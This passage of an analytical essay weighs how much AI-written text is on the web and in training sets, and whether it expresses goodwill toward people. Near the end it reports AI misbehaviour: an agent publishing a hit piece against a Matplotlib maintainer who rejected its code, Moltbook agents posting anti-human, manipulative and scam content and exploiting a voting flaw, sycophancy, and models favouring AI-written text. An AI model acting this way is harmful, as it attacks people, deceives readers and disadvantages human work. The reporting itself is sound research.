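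A level share of new pages can go together with a rising share of all pages, for the same reason that a bath keeps filling when the tap is not opened any further. Let s be the AI-written share of all pages, n the share among pages that are new or newly rewritten, and r the fraction of the crawl that such pages replace each year. Then

growth of s per year = r × (n − s).

With n at 50% and r at 30%, the AI-written share of all pages grows by 12 percentage points a year when it is at 10%, and by 6 points a year when it is at 30%. Growth continues to slow as the share approaches 50%.

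The speed-up is harder to explain if n is level. Some of it is to be expected, because AI's share of new articles was still rising in the earlier period and had levelled off by the later one. A rough calculation for English-only pages shows how much this explains. AI's share of new articles averaged about 35% in the earlier period and 50% in the later one. Visokay and colleagues' estimates put its share of all English-only pages at an average of about 9% and then 24%. The difference n − s is about 26 points in both periods, so if r stayed the same, growth should have stayed the same too. But Visokay and colleagues found that growth rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year.

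One possible explanation is that AI writing levelled off in articles while it spread to other kinds of page. Service businesses such as plumbers and clinics make up 36% of the mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan examined, a larger share than publishers.

Existing sites may also have started replacing their old text faster. He and Govindan looked at 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14% of them, the later pages looked clearly more machine-written than the earlier ones, compared with about 1% when the researchers shuffled the dates. If a business has a chatbot rewrite a page from 2018, the AI-written share of all pages goes up, but the change may not show up in a study that sorts pages by publication date.

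The acceleration could also be partly an artefact of the detector. If each language group's acceleration is multiplied by its share of pages, English-only pages contribute about 1.5 points to the overall acceleration, bilingual pages 1.6, and pages without English 0.4. So nearly half comes from bilingual pages, on which the open Pangram model produces by far the most false positives. In the small trial where Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate change over time, the late rise became a decline.

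The Pew data give some reason to think the speed-up is real. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 1.6% of .com pages in the first half of 2023, 5.5% in the first half of 2025 and 9.4% in 2026. The share therefore grew by about 1.9 points a year at first, then by 3.9. Their procedure produced few false flags on old pages, so templates that trigger false flags are a less likely explanation. But both studies use the same detector, so a rise in its sensitivity would produce a false speed-up in both.

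The plateau could instead be a detection error. Site figures from He and Govindan also stop rising in 2025, and they suspect that their detector is missing text from newer models. This objection is weaker against Graphite's result, because Graphite tested its detectors on models from as late as 2026 and no detector missed more than 5% of any model's articles. The main gap in those tests is human-edited drafts. Graphite attributes the plateau to marketers learning that AI articles do badly in search results.

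There is good evidence that the AI-written share of all web pages is still rising, and fairly good evidence that the share of new articles has stopped rising. It is much less certain whether the rise across all pages has really sped up. If about half of new pages continue to be AI-written, that rise must slow before the share of all pages reaches half.

### Where the AI-written text is

AI-written text is least common on the most prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a domain highly when many other high-scoring domains link to it. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the top tier contained AI-written text, compared with 27.5% in the lowest tier. The top tier consists of about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive, Harvard and the Financial Times. The two lowest tiers contain the sites of small businesses and local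 groups, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and an Elks Lodge in Florida.

The two lowest tiers account for 79% of the growth since December 2021, as Visokay and colleagues emphasise, largely because they hold 70.5% of the pages. But the AI-written share also rose faster there, by 24 points compared with 16 in the other tiers, with the mix of pages held fixed.

Government and university sites have much less AI-written text than commercial ones. Visokay and colleagues estimate 29.5% for .com pages, 14.6% for .org, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. Bestvater and colleagues found 9.4%, 4.6%, 1.0% and 0.8% in their English pages from 2026. The first set of estimates is at least three times as high as the second, but in both, the share for .com is about twice that for .org, and the shares for .edu and .gov are much lower. Part of the difference between domains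 comes from the kinds of page on each. When Visokay and colleagues gave every domain type the same mix of languages, page lengths and tiers, .com fell to 26.4% and .gov rose to 7.5%. The adjusted figures for .gov and .edu are unreliable, because most of the combinations of language, length and tier they depend on don't occur on those sites.

The estimate also varies by language. It is 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages without English. That gap has grown from 6.5 points in January 2025 to 15.8 points. Much of it is probably real, but its true size is uncertain because the open Pangram model detects so little of the AI-written text in other languages.

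Long pages are about twice as likely as short ones to contain AI-written text. The estimates are 30.2% for pages of 300 words or more and 15.2% for pages under 150 words, assuming the detectors are equally sensitive at every length. If they are, the AI-written share of a crawl is higher when measured by words than by pages, which matters for training sets because models train on words.

Financial incentives explain much of the pattern. He and Govindan found a clear one, such as ads or a service for sale, on 79.6% of the mostly machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 59.9% of the others. Personal and organizational sites, a group that would include the gardener's, made up 2% of the mostly machine-written sites and 20% of the rest. The most extreme sites exist only to attract search traffic. One group of 18 sites, whose ad revenue all goes to the same account, has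 published more than 290,000 posts. Each site covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to a single invented author.

Many such sites use established domains. CGS.org once belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. About two-thirds of the mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. Studies that use a site's age to tell human text from machine text would misclassify these sites.

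AI-written text seems to be much less common in articles from established publishers than in web articles in general. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local outlets. Graphite found that about half of all new English articles online were mostly AI-written at that time.

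It is less clear how often people come across this text. Graphite reports that AI-written articles mostly do not appear in Google and ChatGPT. In 2025, He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing, and for 43.8% of them the first ten results included at least one mostly machine-written site. Those sites ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12, compared with 11 for the others. The two findings concern different search engines and kinds of question, so both may be right.

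### What a crawl leaves out

Common Crawl misses text behind logins, text inside apps, and sites that disallow crawlers. Visokay and colleagues point out that this excludes many of the major social platforms, even where anybody can read the posts. Paywalled sites are probably underrepresented, according to the Pew Research Center. Common Crawl also doesn't run a page's scripts as a browser does, so a page that needs scripts to display its text can look almost empty.

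Most single comments and product reviews are too short for the detectors, so they go uncounted even when the crawler reaches them. When a page collects enough of them to qualify, as a long comment thread does, Visokay and colleagues score the whole thread as one document, even if half the comments are human and half are generated.

No single correction would account for the text that crawls miss. He and Govindan cite studies that found AI-written text growing sharply on Medium and Quora but slowly on Reddit. If paywalled newspapers resemble the ones in the audit, leaving them out makes the AI-written share of a crawl higher than the AI-written share of what people read. A developer who trains on Common Crawl is missing the same text, so the crawl's own figure is the useful one for training sets. But much of what people write to and about one another is in short posts and comments, which neither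 the crawls nor the detectors cover well.

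## How much AI-written text reaches training sets

Visokay and colleagues conclude from the growth of AI-written text on the web that earlier language models increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones. That is true only if the text gets through the processing that turns a crawl into a training set. This processing can change the share of AI-written text substantially. For example, a crawl that is 24% AI-written could produce a training set that is 5% or 20% AI-written.

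Some AI-written text certainly reaches training sets. FineWeb is an open training set built from Common Crawl. In 2024, its developers counted phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "as a large language model", in successive crawls. The counts stayed roughly level until early 2023 and then rose steeply. Small models trained on the newest crawls scored at least as well on benchmarks as models trained on older crawls, so the developers concluded only that the new text did not seem to do drastic harm at that scale. Their method was crude, since people also write "delve" and most chatbot text contains none of the phrases.

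*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) combines four such markers with an estimate of the probability that each text is AI-generated. Both measures are flat until ChatGPT's release and rise sharply afterwards in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's more educational pages, and in Nemotron-CC, a dataset from NVIDIA. Every page in FineWeb-Edu has passed a quality classifier, so such classifiers do not keep AI-written text out.

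These trends don't show what share of the text is AI-written. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a million English documents from FineWeb that Pangram's commercial detector had labelled as human-written or AI-generated. But it included only documents of at least 500 words in eight formats, and excluded those that Pangram labelled as mixed, so the share of AI-generated documents in its sample can't be taken as the share in FineWeb.

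The amount of AI-written text in a training set depends heavily on when its pages were crawled. DCLM-Baseline, another widely used open set, ends in 2022, and the pool behind it probably contains only a small amount of AI-written text, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). Developers can also be selective about what they include, because Common Crawl is much larger than a typical training set. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at more than 100 trillion tokens and typical training sets at 200 billion to 20 trillion.

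### Extraction and duplicates

Most crawled pages are discarded for having too little English text before anyone judges their quality. In He and Govindan's sample of 50 million pages from crawls since 2020, only 32% had at least 200 tokens of English after software removed menus and footers. Long pages are about twice as likely as short ones to contain AI-written text, so discarding short pages probably raises the AI-written share of what remains.

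Cleaning can also turn human text into AI-written text. *ReScraper* (2026) compares several tools that use language models to clean scraped pages. Some only delete material, but in DataOrchestra, a small model marks each chunk of a page to be dropped, kept or cleaned, and can send a chunk to a larger model for rewriting. The gardener's page could enter a training set this way as AI-edited text, even though she typed every word of it.

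The next step, removing duplicates, probably cuts human text more than AI text. The gardener's page has been online since March 2024 and may appear in dozens of crawls, while a page that a chatbot wrote last month appears in one. Deduplication also reduces the many copies of a news agency report to a single document, but a thousand generated articles about pruning can all count as distinct because chatbots vary their wording.

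Suppose the gardener has a chatbot rewrite her page in 2026. The new version replaces the old one on the web, but older crawls still hold her original. If the two versions differ enough, a developer who uses both old and new crawls will keep both, so the rewrite adds AI-written text to the training set without removing hers. If the chatbot changes only a few phrases, the software will treat the versions as near-copies, and a developer who keeps the latest copy, as Olmo 3's did, will lose the original and keep the polished one.

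### Rules and quality classifiers

Rule-based filters look for signs that a page isn't ordinary prose. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) quotes a FineWeb rule that discards a document if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The Dolma filter, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its training data, drops lines that don't end in punctuation, then rejects pages with heavy repetition, too few common English words or too many bullet points. A chatbot's article in full sentences should pass easily, though one that is mostly bulleted lists might not.

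These rules are much better at catching cruder machine text. Some website owners trap crawlers in mazes of automatically generated nonsense, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that FineWeb's filters kept only 3% of such pages.

He and Govindan applied the Dolma filter before they looked for machine-written sites. About 85% of the recent pages with enough English text passed it, and they classified a site only if 15 of its pages passed all their filters. So the mostly machine-written sites they counted consist of pages that at least one real training filter accepts. Their counts can't show whether machine-written pages pass more often than human-written ones.

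Some older pipelines kept pages that resembled a reference text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, CCNet, which scored pages by how well simple language models trained on Wikipedia could predict them. It also cites a finding that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favor writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. The choice of reference text is therefore also a choice of style, and in newer pipelines a language model has often written that text.

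The quality classifier in *DataComp-LM* (2024), the project behind DCLM-Baseline, was trained to tell good examples from ordinary web text, as Olmo 3's was. Some of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and the rest were questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with its top-scoring answer. The classifier, a fastText model, scored pages by their words and short phrases, and the developers kept those above a chosen percentile.

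*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that these good examples are mostly instructions and questions with answers, not encyclopedia or book prose. A classifier that works from words and phrases cannot reliably distinguish a useful explanation from text that is only phrased like a chatbot's explanation. An article that a chatbot wrote to attract search traffic could therefore score well because of its phrasing.

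*GneissWeb* (2025) describes a classifier that depends even more on models. Of its 200,000 examples of good text, 190,000 were textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles written by Mixtral, an open model. A larger version of Mixtral rated web pages for educational value. Pages it rated highly became the other 10,000 good examples, and pages it rated low became the bad examples. GneissWeb used this classifier alongside the one from DCLM.

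FineWeb-Edu's developers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score web pages for educational value, then trained a classifier to predict those scores (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). The examples were ordinary web pages, so the classifier did not learn to look for model-written text. But if Llama gave higher scores to prose like its own, the classifier would have learned that preference. *FinerWeb-10BT* defines the text it wants as human-written, but expects language models to judge quality well because they produce fluent, readable text themselves. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) similarly questions whether such classifiers reward style over content.

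Developers have a strong reason to use these classifiers anyway. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, models trained on FineWeb-Edu needed almost ten times fewer tokens to match the final score of models trained on Matrix, another open dataset. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* projects that training on unfiltered Common Crawl would eventually beat training on data selected by the filters it tested, but that this could take up to 10^30 computing operations, far more than any training run uses today.

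The subject of a page can have the opposite effect. Much of the web's AI-written text is on the sites of plumbers, clinics and other service businesses, and a classifier for educational value should discard most of it. University and government pages, which contain little AI-written text, should score well. The net effect depends on the cut-off and on whether the classifier's bias toward chatbot phrasing outweighs its bias against sales copy. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an open dataset filtered with a classifier adapted from DCLM's. Its developers set an extremely low threshold, just to remove noise, so the classifier's bias toward certain phrasing should hardly matter in that dataset.

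### One direct test

*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put human and model-written YouTube comments through the same training-data filters. The human comments were on nearly 7,500 videos from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots could have written them. Then 35 models wrote comments on the same videos. In one version, a single model wrote all the comments on a video. In another, several models each wrote about a different aspect of the video, such as the plot or a technical detail.

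Single comments are too short for these filters, so Tripto and colleagues joined them into documents of 256 to 512 tokens. They removed duplicates, documents that were hard to read or unusually unpredictable, and documents too close in meaning to others. Documents made from human comments, or from comments by several models on different aspects, were kept most often. The quality classifier put most of the other model-written documents in its middle tier, while its ratings of human documents varied more. Both had low educational value.

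So the AI-written comments had no general advantage, and the most repetitive ones did worse. The comparison favored the human comments, though, because the researchers had already removed spam and toxic comments from them. Joining comments on the same video also makes a model's repetitiveness more obvious than it would be on ordinary web pages, where each AI-written article usually stands alone and has its own subject. A test on articles could easily give different results.

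### A worked example

The effect of any filter comes down to one ratio. If it keeps a fraction k(AI) of AI-written pages and k(human) of human pages, then

AI-to-human ratio after = AI-to-human ratio before × k(AI) / k(human).

A hypothetical developer has five crawls of 1,000 pages each. Four date from before 2022 and contain no AI-written text. The fifth is from August 2026 and is 24% AI-written, close to Visokay and colleagues' estimate. The other numbers are made up. The four old crawls together contain 2,000 distinct pages, 400 of which appear unchanged in the newest crawl. The developer then applies a classifier that keeps 20% of human pages and 30% of AI-written ones.

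| Stage | Human pages | AI-written pages | AI-written share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five crawls | 4,760 | 240 | 4.8% |
| After removing duplicates | 2,360 | 240 | 9.2% |
| After the classifier | 472 | 72 | 13.2% |
| If the newest crawl then counts twice | 624 | 144 | 18.8% |
| If pages found only in old crawls count twice instead | 792 | 72 | 8.3% |

Removing duplicates nearly doubles the AI-written share because all the duplicates are human-written. If the classifier kept 10% of AI-written pages instead of 30%, the share after the classifier step would be 4.8%, the same as at the start. If it still kept 30%, but the estimate for the newest crawl were the 10% that Pew Research Center found for English pages in July 2026, the share after that step would be 5.7%.

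Most training sets also include books, code and scientific papers. If the web supplied three-quarters of the set and the other sources contained no AI-written text, the AI-written share would fall from 13.2% of the web text to 9.9% of the whole set. People also use chatbots to write code and papers, so the share would fall by less than that.

Developers may give recent crawls extra weight because they want the training data to cover recent events. In this example, that choice alone raises the share of AI-written text from 13.2% to 18.8%, even if the developer has no view on such text.

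### Attempts to screen it out

A developer who wanted less AI-written text would have to find it first. *Code2Doc* (2025), which presents a set of explanatory notes from computer code, uses rules to detect AI-written notes so that future models don't train on the output of earlier ones. The rules look for stock phrases, unusually uniform formatting, and notes that include nearly every standard section. They flagged 387 notes, or 2.9% of the set. The last rule would count against a careful programmer who filled in every section, and it would miss a short, casual note that a model was asked to write.

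Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, take a more general approach and score whole batches of text. Their method needs no labelled AI text and no access to the model that wrote it, only a sample of text from before language models were common. It measures three things in each batch:

- how varied the vocabulary is;
- how quickly the frequencies of word sequences fall off from common to rare ones;
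- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is.

AI-written text should have a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare sequences and less disagreement. The batch's score is its distance from the old text on all three measures together:

s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)],

where f holds the batch's three values, μ holds their averages in the old text, and Σ records how much the values vary there and how far they move together. Dividing by Σ prevents two measures that usually rise and fall together from counting double. The developer removes the highest-scoring batches until the rest look like the old text.

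The results so far are weak. In one test, which used repetitive sentences that people wrote by hand as the contamination, the combined score had a correlation of 0.93 with the amount of contamination, but vocabulary alone did slightly better, at 0.97. In another test, the score separated generated documents from human ones fairly well. But that test used only 12 documents of each kind at a time, and the generated ones came from models with at most 135 million parameters, which write far less fluently than current chatbots. Myakala and colleagues have not yet compared their method with Binoculars or tested it on models trained repeatedly on each other's output, the case for which they designed it.

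They also tested whether removing suspicious batches helps a model learn. They mixed eight invented facts into a small collection of text, 70% of it contaminated, and trained a small model on what was left after various amounts of pruning. The model recalled seven or eight of the facts even without pruning, so pruning could hardly improve recall. Removing 75% of the batches also removed some of the facts, and recall fell.

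Computing time is another obstacle to screening. On a single processor core, the three small models take about 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens, or millions of hours for a trillion-token training set. Graphics chips would cut this time a great deal, but Myakala and colleagues had none to test. Developers also have little incentive to pay for screening while AI-written web text doesn't obviously lower benchmark scores.

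### Synthetic data

Many developers add AI-written text on purpose. Some have models write text from scratch, such as the textbooks and how-to articles that GneissWeb gives as examples. Others have models rewrite existing web pages, and *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) calls the result a synthetic rewrite. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents its method as a way to increase the quality and quantity of pretraining data. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC includes model-written versions of web pages, and the developers of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 also report using rephrased or generated text in pretraining.

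Training on AI-rewritten text is likely to become more common as models get larger. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* fits formulas that predict a model's error from its training budget and the fraction of its data that is rewritten. The best fraction rises with scale and differs between math, code, question answering and general web text.

By a rough comparison, Olmo 3's training data could contain as much AI-written text picked up accidentally from web crawls as synthetic text added deliberately. More than half of its 100 billion midtraining tokens were synthetic, which is about 1% of the roughly 6 trillion tokens used before the assistant stage. Its 104 crawls ended in December 2024, when Visokay and colleagues' estimates imply that about 11% of eligible pages were AI-written. Most of the crawls were older and contained far less AI-written text.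 However, the deliberately added text was concentrated in a short stage near the end of pretraining, where it made up most of the data.

A training set's AI-written share includes both accidental text and synthetic data. If 10% of a developer's web text is AI-written, and the final set is one-fifth synthetic data and four-fifths web text, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. Thousands of website owners, using different chatbots for different purposes, set the tone of the accidental text. A developer can produce the synthetic text with one model and one instruction, so asking for "a warm, patient explanation" could change the tone of millions of pages. A rewrite of the gardener's page would probably keep her advice about pruning, but whether it kept her reassurance to beginners would depend on the instruction.

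### What developers keep to themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the numbers needed for the worked example. They don't say which crawls they use, what fraction of pages each filter keeps, how often they repeat each source, or how much of the text their own models wrote. *The FineWeb Datasets* notes that the developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 also used classifiers trained on model-written ratings, but never released the datasets they applied them to.

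Developers can release a model for anyone to download without describing its training data. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open model trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about new models, found almost nothing of interest in its training-data documentation. Without better documentation, researchers can only guess at the AI-written share for the models that most people use, though they can estimate it for FineWeb or Olmo 3's training data.

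## What attitudes toward people AI-written text expresses

The argument's third premise is that AI-written text is friendlier to people than the human text it dilutes. Researchers have mostly tested narrower claims, such as whether AI-written text sounds cheerful or avoids insults.

### Tone, politeness, helpfulness and goodwill

A cheerful tone comes from upbeat words. Politeness means following the conventions of respect, such as apologizing and not insulting anyone. A text is helpful if reading it leaves its readers better off. Goodwill toward people in general means wanting them to fare well, including those who will never buy anything or return the favor. An AI could be polite to people while exterminating them, so the dispute between Soares and Christiano is about goodwill.

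| Text | Cheerful | Polite | Helpful to the reader | Goodwill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales copy for pruning shears that break in a week | Yes | Yes | No | None needed |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help you poison your neighbor's tree" | No | Yes | Not in the way the reader wanted | Perhaps, toward the neighbor |
| A courteous letter from a scammer posing as a bank | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
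| "Get off that ladder, you idiot, the branch is going!" | No | No | Yes | Probably |

Goodwill is the hardest of the four to measure because it depends on the intent behind the text as well as the words. The scammer's letter could match a real bank's letter sentence for sentence. The gardener who tells beginners not to worry about cutting too much probably means it kindly, but a chatbot could write the same line for a page whose owner only wants visitors to see the ads.

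*Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), a study of how students and Wikipedia editors recognize AI writing, quotes a student who found all the right things in such text but felt it "doesn't seem like a person who cares about the issue". Students in that study mostly described AI writing as neutral, without emotion or opinions. The experienced readers in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) called its tone consistently neutral or positive and its conclusions overly optimistic. Press coverage of how chatbots write may have shaped some of these impressions.

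### A test of cheerfulness

Dolezal and colleagues measured tone on a much larger scale, using the same pages from which they derived their 35% estimate for new pages. They tested whether AI-written text was making the web "increasingly sanitized and artificially cheerful", as 72% of the American adults they surveyed believed.

Dolezal and colleagues gave a sentiment classifier the first 500 characters of each page's text, or about 80 words. The classifier, trained on 124 million tweets, labels a text negative, neutral or positive, whichever is most probable. They then compared the share of positive pages in each of 33 monthly samples with the amount of AI-written text that Pangram's detector found. The correlation was 0.56 (p = 0.0003), so months with more AI-written text tended to have a larger share of positive pages. The mean positive-sentiment score was 0.70 for AI-generated or AI-assisted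 pages and 0.34 for the others. By the mixing formula from the first section, text that is 35% AI-written would have an average score of about 0.47, compared with 0.34 if none of it were.

The correlation is weak evidence that AI-written text caused the rise in positivity, because the AI-written share would correlate with anything else that grew between 2022 and 2025. If the Internet Archive had saved more shop pages each year, for example, the web would have looked more positive even without AI-written text. Checking whether positivity jumped in the same months as AI-written text did would be a stricter test, but Dolezal and colleagues do not report one.

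The gap between 0.70 for AI-written pages and 0.34 for human pages is better evidence, though the two groups also contain different kinds of pages. He and Govindan found that 79.6% of mostly machine-written sites are commercial, against 59.9% of other sites, and commercial pages tend to be upbeat whoever writes them. If tone depended only on whether a page is commercial, and non-commercial pages were never positive, commercial pages would need to average 0.57 for human pages to average 0.34. AI-written pages would then average 0.45, so even in this extreme case the commercial difference would explain only 0.11 of the 0.36 gap. The two studies sampled different sites, and differences between kinds of business could explain more, but chatbots probably write more cheerfully than people do about the same things.

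A bigger problem for the third premise is that the classifier has no category for attitudes toward people. It treats "This vacuum cleaner is wonderful" and "people are wonderful" as equally positive. It might well give a high score to "Great news, the city is finally clearing out those homeless people!" and a low score to a page about the symptoms of carbon monoxide poisoning. Businesses also put their welcome at the top of a web page, so the first 80 words may not represent the rest.

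Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether AI-written text narrows the range of ideas. They calculated the average cosine similarity between pairs of pages, which is 1 for identical meanings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.070 for AI-written pages, about a third higher than the 0.053 for other pages. Across months, the correlation between similarity and the amount of AI-written text was 0.47 (p = 0.004).

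Both averages are close to zero, so two random AI-written pages have very little in common. The measure also depends heavily on subject, since two pages about blocked drains will be similar whoever wrote them. The measure is therefore only indirect evidence that AI-written text expresses a narrower range of attitudes. A separate test of writing style found no significant change.

The closest evidence on helpfulness is a test of accuracy, in which Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between AI-written text and false claims. But the fact-checkers covered only about 250 websites, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. The test also would not have counted claims as false if they were too vague to check.

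### Petitions before and after a writing tool

Two trends can rise together without one causing the other, and a study of petitions avoids this problem by comparing countries. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. People in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before people in Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million petitions and compared changes in the first three countries with changes in Australia over the same weeks. This comparison cancels out any trend that affected all four countries equally.

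By one estimate, AI generated over half of the petitions written with access to the tool. Access lengthened the median petition from 110 words to 164 and raised its reading level by one and a half school grades. Petitions also became more alike, with average similarity rising 23% from 0.24. The most common verbs in titles had been short ones such as "stop" and "let", but "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent after the tool arrived. Independent raters judged petitions written with access to be better and more persuasive on average, but these petitions were no more likely to reach ten signatures or attract a comment.

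People often start petitions because they are angry on somebody's behalf. The same person, with the same concern, could write "Stop evicting our neighbors" or "Establish a framework for tenant protection", but the second title shows much less of that concern. Corpus and colleagues did not measure sentiment or attitudes toward people, so their results can't show whether petitions became kinder. The results do suggest that AI drafting replaces blunt language, some of which expresses goodwill.

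Researchers can measure attitudes separately from tone. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), they had the open model Gemma 3 improve people's posts on several topics, including 400 on feminism, and compared the opinions expressed before and after. The edits shifted posts in favor of every topic except atheism. The models tested expressed a positive opinion of atheism when asked, yet their edits tended to push people's posts against it. So the opinions a model expresses about people when asked may be a poor guide to the attitudes it adds while editing. Using the same method on posts about human beings would test the third premise much better than a sentiment score would.

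### Hostility and what toxicity scores miss

Chatbots are considerably less rude than people in the same conversations. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions by itself, such as posting a comment) continue real Reddit discussions about entertainment, games, technology and relationships. The agents' comments were more positive than the human ones and substantially less toxic, whether or not the agents had personas based on real Reddit users. Both groups started from the same discussions, so a difference in subject can't explain much of the gap.

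The agents' comments were also far more alike than people's, with an average similarity of 0.54, or 0.46 with personas, compared with 0.23 for people. But AI-written comments were useful to people in a separate experiment with 221 students. The agents' presence seemed to broaden what the students wrote, and it cut the share of participants who received no reply from 63% to between 21% and 27%.

The agents' low toxicity is a default that a prompt can change. When researchers had models imitate particular social media users for *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), nearly all the models wrote replies that were mostly more toxic than the user's typical post. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues gave 77 models openings such as "We are" to complete. Completions from nearly all the base models and some of the post-trained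 models favored the speaker's own group and disparaged others.

Toxicity scores have the same weakness as sentiment scores. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* uses a rating that counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. By that definition, the warning about the ladder is probably more toxic than the scammer's letter. Propaganda can also be warm toward its readers while turning them against other people. He and Govindan cite studies that found machine-written text in election disinformation and growing amounts of it in malicious email. Nobody knows how much of the AI-written web is like this.

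### What AI agents wrote about people on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Humans aren't officially allowed to post, so the site looks like a good place to see what models write to each other about people. It soon became famous for manifestos against humanity.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied 137,485 posts from the site's first nine days. They used keywords to classify 9.92% of posts as pro-human and 0.47% as anti-human, a ratio of 21 to 1. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of AI text's attitudes toward people, but keywords can't distinguish sincere posts from satire. They also have no equivalent figure for a human forum, and the third premise depends on that comparison.

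The hostile posts attracted a lot of attention. One called "NUCLEAR WAR" received 730,718 upvotes, though the dataset contains only 27,269 agents. Another agent had published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system, so the votes are a poor measure of approval.

It is also unclear who wrote the hostile posts. A security flaw let people post as any agent, and about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li concludes that people were responsible for most of the hostility. The drop alone is not strong evidence for this, since the novelty may have been wearing off and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether human-run or automatic accounts returned first. Stronger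 evidence is that none of the themes that made Moltbook famous began with an agent that was clearly posting on its own schedule.

Some of the friendliness had a human source too. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of posts contained affectionate references to "my human". Li traced the phrase to instructions from the site's developers, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. If Zhang and colleagues' keywords matched such posts, the 21-to-1 ratio partly reflects those instructions.

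*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, reports worse results. It classed 3.1% of 2.5 million posts and comments from 40 days as toxic, 17.3% as manipulative and 7.2% as malicious, which covers scams, leaks of private information and instructions for abuse. Ten accounts produced about a fifth of all this material. The labels are rough, because software assigned them by comparing each text with examples that people had labeled. The manipulative category is also very broad, and includes both love-bombing (overwhelming someone with affection) and anti-human rhetoric.

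Rudeness can be a very poor measure of ill will. On economic topics, Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 48.5% of posts and comments as malicious but only 0.16% as toxic. These are polite scams, and a filter that looked for insults would let nearly all of them through. This also helps explain how Chakraborty and colleagues could find Moltbook even more positive and less toxic than their own simulated discussions.

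Flattery was also common. Moltbook's developers changed the agents' instructions six times during the study. This affected how much the agents posted but not their sycophantic tone, so Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute that tone to the models themselves. Dolezal and colleagues also cite sycophancy as a reason AI-written web pages are cheerful. Flattery can sound exactly like goodwill. The gardener's reassurance is useful because beginners do cut too much, but the same words would do harm if they persuaded someone to keep cutting off every fruiting branch.

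When agents do become hostile, they may not stay hostile for long. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found that hostile early posts led to more conflict in later replies, but that agents usually left an argument instead of escalating it.

There are exceptions outside Moltbook. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent. The agent published a response that Shambaugh called "an angry hit piece", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*, the response accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy, and the agent later apologized. One incident does not change the proportions in a training set, but it shows that agents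 can publish personal attacks on the open web, where crawlers may collect them.

### A preference for model-written text

A model can write politely and still make choices that put people at a disadvantage. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. They asked each model which item it would recommend, and repeated each comparison with the order reversed. Human raters, who did not know which descriptions were AI-written, chose between the same kinds of pairs.

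| Item | Models choosing GPT-4's description | People choosing GPT-4's description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The models preferred GPT-4's descriptions more often than people did, which suggests that quality alone doesn't explain the models' preference. Laurito and colleagues call this difference an implicit "antihuman" bias. However, they had only 13 human raters, and the gap disappeared for film summaries by the older GPT-3.5, which models chose 56% of the time and people 57%.

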